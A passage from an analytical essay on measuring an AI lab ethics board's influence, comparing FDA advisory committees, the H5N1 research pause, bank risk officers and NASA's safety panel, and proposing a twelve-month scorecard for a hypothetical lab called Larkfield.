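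The FDA also asked for advice less often, holding 50 meetings of its drug committees in 2012 and 18 in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, takes the decline as a sign that the agency is strategic about when it consults outsiders. Daval and colleagues also mention the cost of preparing for meetings and the pandemic. Whatever the reason, a lab could improve its record of following advice in the same way, by asking less often and keeping its hardest decisions off the agenda.

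The FDA's record shows that a divided vote is easier to ignore, so an ethics board has reason to spend an extra week trying to turn a seven-to-two vote into a unanimous one. But it shouldn't expect a lab to follow its advice 78 percent of the time, as the FDA did. The FDA is a regulator, and when it accepts a committee's objection, the company can't sell the drug. The law also requires its committees to meet in public, so the agency can be criticized publicly for ignoring them, as it was when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against a nearly unanimous vote. Larkfield's board privately advises the company that wants to make the product.

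### The bird-flu papers

By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) partly funded the work. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

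In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in this kind of work, which lasted about a year. At the end of March the biosecurity board considered revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. One of its members, Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting's organizers had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that result. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June. The authors had planned to publish everything, so the advice delayed them by some months and had little other effect.

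The government did much more in October 2014, when the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could be expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause affected 21 NIH projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government, drawing on the biosecurity board's advice, introduced a special review for such experiments.

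It would be too simple to call the board a failure based on events up to December 2012, or a success based on events up to 2017. Accidents with anthrax and other dangerous germs at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014 helped bring about the pause, which might never have happened without them.

The lesson of the NIH exemptions applies well to an AI lab. The pause lasted three years, but nearly half of the affected projects continued, so someone who knew only its length would overestimate its effect. A board that reports a hold on a line of research should also say how many projects the lab exempted.

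But NIH could stop an experiment by withholding a grant, and no outside funder has that power over a large AI company. The White House could only ask privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily, and OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly privately funded. At Larkfield, the board of directors comes closest to having NIH's power, because it can refuse to approve a budget. An ethics board whose advice never reaches the directors has less influence than the biosecurity board had in 2012, when it achieved little more than a delay.

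### Risk officers at banks

Banks are a better test of whether internal checks reduce risk, because there are many of them and they publish their accounts. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the 74 largest listed bank holding companies in the United States. They scored each on the strength and independence of its risk management, including the standing of its chief risk officer. Companies with high scores in 2006, just before the financial crisis, held fewer of the privately issued mortgage securities that later collapsed.

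A cautious bank may both hire a strong risk officer and take fewer risks, even if the officer has no effect. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself in different years from 2000 to 2008, which removes the effect of any fixed trait of the bank. They still found lower risk when controls were stronger, and the result held when they allowed for banks adjusting their controls in response to their risks. The version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* published in the *Journal of Finance* covers 1995 to 2010 and found that banks with stronger controls were less exposed to extreme losses and earned a higher return on their assets. This is the best evidence in any of these fields that an internal check changes what an organization does, but it can't rule out that a new chief executive made a bank more cautious and strengthened its controls at the same time.

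A committee alone seems to do less. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) found in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* that setting up a board risk committee does not reduce a bank's risk on average. In their theory, such a committee can be valuable without making the bank safer, so they don't regard this as a failure. But an AI company that announces a new safety committee shouldn't get credit for lower risk until something else changes.

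A chief risk officer is an executive, so the findings on banks support making the head of safety an executive more than they support ethics boards in general. Larkfield's board might achieve more by getting the head of safety a seat among the top executives and an independent budget than by asking for another committee.

A bank executive who overrules a risk officer may also have to explain the decision to a regulator with the power to restrict the business, and most AI labs have no such regulator. Researchers can also check a bank's controls against its losses in a crisis, but nobody can yet check an AI lab's safety work against the disasters it is supposed to prevent. A board therefore has to judge its own influence by what the lab does.

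### NASA's safety panel before *Columbia*

The closest parallel to an ethics board is NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advised the agency for decades on how to balance safety against a schedule. Congress created the panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the panel "independent, but often not very influential" in its *Report Volume I* (2003).

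In 1995 a different committee, led by the former flight director Christopher Kraft, told NASA that the shuttle was mature and needed much less oversight. The safety panel objected that this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps." NASA followed Kraft's advice, which was also expected to save money. A year later the panel concluded that the changes had not created unacceptable risks. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes this judgment as "passing grades" that proved temporary.

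NASA formally agreed in 2000 that it needed to plan further ahead. But the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2001* (2002) warned that NASA had since spent money meant for long-term safety improvements on current operations, and that the panel's concerns had "never been greater." From one budget request to the next, NASA cut its planned five-year spending on shuttle upgrades by 34 percent, from $1.836 billion to $1.220 billion.

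After 15 years with the panel, Blomberg repeated the warning to a House subcommittee in April 2002, so the people who controlled NASA's money heard it too (*Statement of Richard Blomberg, Former Chair, Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*).

NASA answered the panel's 20 findings that May and agreed with 19 of them. In one of the 19, the panel had asked NASA to keep the planned funding for a cockpit upgrade. NASA wrote "concur" but reported in the same answer that it had cut the funding to cover only the first half of the upgrade. The panel marked that finding closed. Its next report, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2002* (2003), praised NASA's "excellent progress" in addressing its concerns and asked for money for the second half.

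The panel finished that report before February 1, 2003, when *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. The accident doesn't prove that the panel foresaw it. Blomberg had told Congress that the danger lay in the years of neglect that would follow, rather than in the next flight or two. But the investigators found that tight budgets and schedule pressure were among the causes, and the panel had warned about both more than once.

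NASA eventually did one big thing the panel wanted when, in 2002, it began planning to fly the shuttle until 2020 and to pay for the upgrades this required. The panel claimed that this followed its recommendation, but the investigators say NASA did it because its managers had by then realized that years of cuts had left the program fragile and that no replacement for the shuttle was coming soon. Other advisers had also been calling for more spending on upgrades. The panel probably helped, but nobody could say how much.

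CBS News reported that after the accident, the panel was blamed both for lacking influence and for missing signs of danger. All 11 of its members and consultants resigned in September 2003 so that NASA and Congress could redesign the panel, according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003).

Much of this could happen at an AI lab. Managers can sincerely agree with advice and then spend the money on the next launch. The panel's membership was also vulnerable. In 2001 NASA adopted a new charter that required members to rotate, and five of the nine were soon asked to leave. This happened before the strongest warning, so it wasn't punishment for that warning, but the new members had only just settled in by the end of the year.

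NASA was a public agency whose advisers could publish every year and testify to Congress, which paid for the shuttle, and they still couldn't protect the upgrade budget. An ethics board at a private AI lab usually has no public report and no legislature to send one to. This is the main difference between the two cases, and it means the board probably has even less influence than NASA's advisers did.

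### A twelve-month scorecard

A board should settle what it will measure before it gives its first advice, because afterward everyone will prefer the measure that makes them look best. Larkfield's scorecard after a year might read:

| Measure | Result | How it could mislead | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of research compute, middle count | Up from 9% to 15% | A delayed training run shrinks the total | Units of safety compute |
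| Gates that came due | Two honored, one waived | The lab honors a gate that costs it nothing | Weeks of delay for each gate |
| Replies on time | 11 of 12 | The lab agrees and does nothing | Promises kept by their dates |
| Projects changed after review | 8 of 20 | The lab planned the changes anyway | Changes among projects the board did not review |

The definition of safety share must stay the same all year, and even then the share can rise without any extra safety work. If the delay to L5 leaves 400 units of scaling compute unused, the original 90 units of safety research become 15 percent of the 600 units the lab used. The choice of period also matters. NASA's yearly budget for shuttle upgrades rose by 31 percent from 2001 to 2002, while its plan for the next five years shrank by a third. Larkfield's board should therefore record planned safety compute as well as actual use.

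**Gates.** If all 12 of L5's safeguards had been ready in February, the lab could have honored the gate without delay. The board would still have been right to set it, but the gate wouldn't have slowed anything. A waiver can also be justified. If the outside assessors' test turns out to be faulty, for example, the lab may reasonably go ahead with a different one. The board should publish the reason for each waiver and watch for a rising number of them. It should also check that it is still setting difficult gates, because setting only easy ones would soon give it a perfect record.

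NASA would have scored very well in 2002 on replying to advice, so the board should also count the promises that somebody has checked. A lab that does what it promised should score higher than one that doesn't, even if it replies later.

**Projects changed.** Renaming a project or trimming a small one changes little, so the board should weight each change by the compute it moves. The board can also run an experiment. Suppose Larkfield has 40 medium-sized projects and the board has time to review 20, which it picks at random. It later finds that the lab has changed 8 of the projects it reviewed and 3 of the 20 it didn't. The advice would then account for about 5 of the 8 changes. With numbers this small, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in the board's favor about 8 percent of the time, so the board should repeat the experiment for another year before relying on the result.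 It should still review the largest and most dangerous projects every quarter and leave them out of the experiment.

After twelve months, the board can tell whether a lab is ignoring its advisers, but it can't yet judge advice that takes years to work. It should therefore score each year's recommendations again after two and three years.

An outside assessor should score the advice's effect, because the board wants to look influential, the lab wants to look responsive, and both would gain from counting every agreement as a success. With access to the draft budgets, the assessor could do this in a few days. For Larkfield, the assessor might conclude that the advice added 30 to 50 units of safety compute in the first quarter, delayed L5 by up to 11 weeks and changed perhaps five projects, which would be a very good year for an ethics board.
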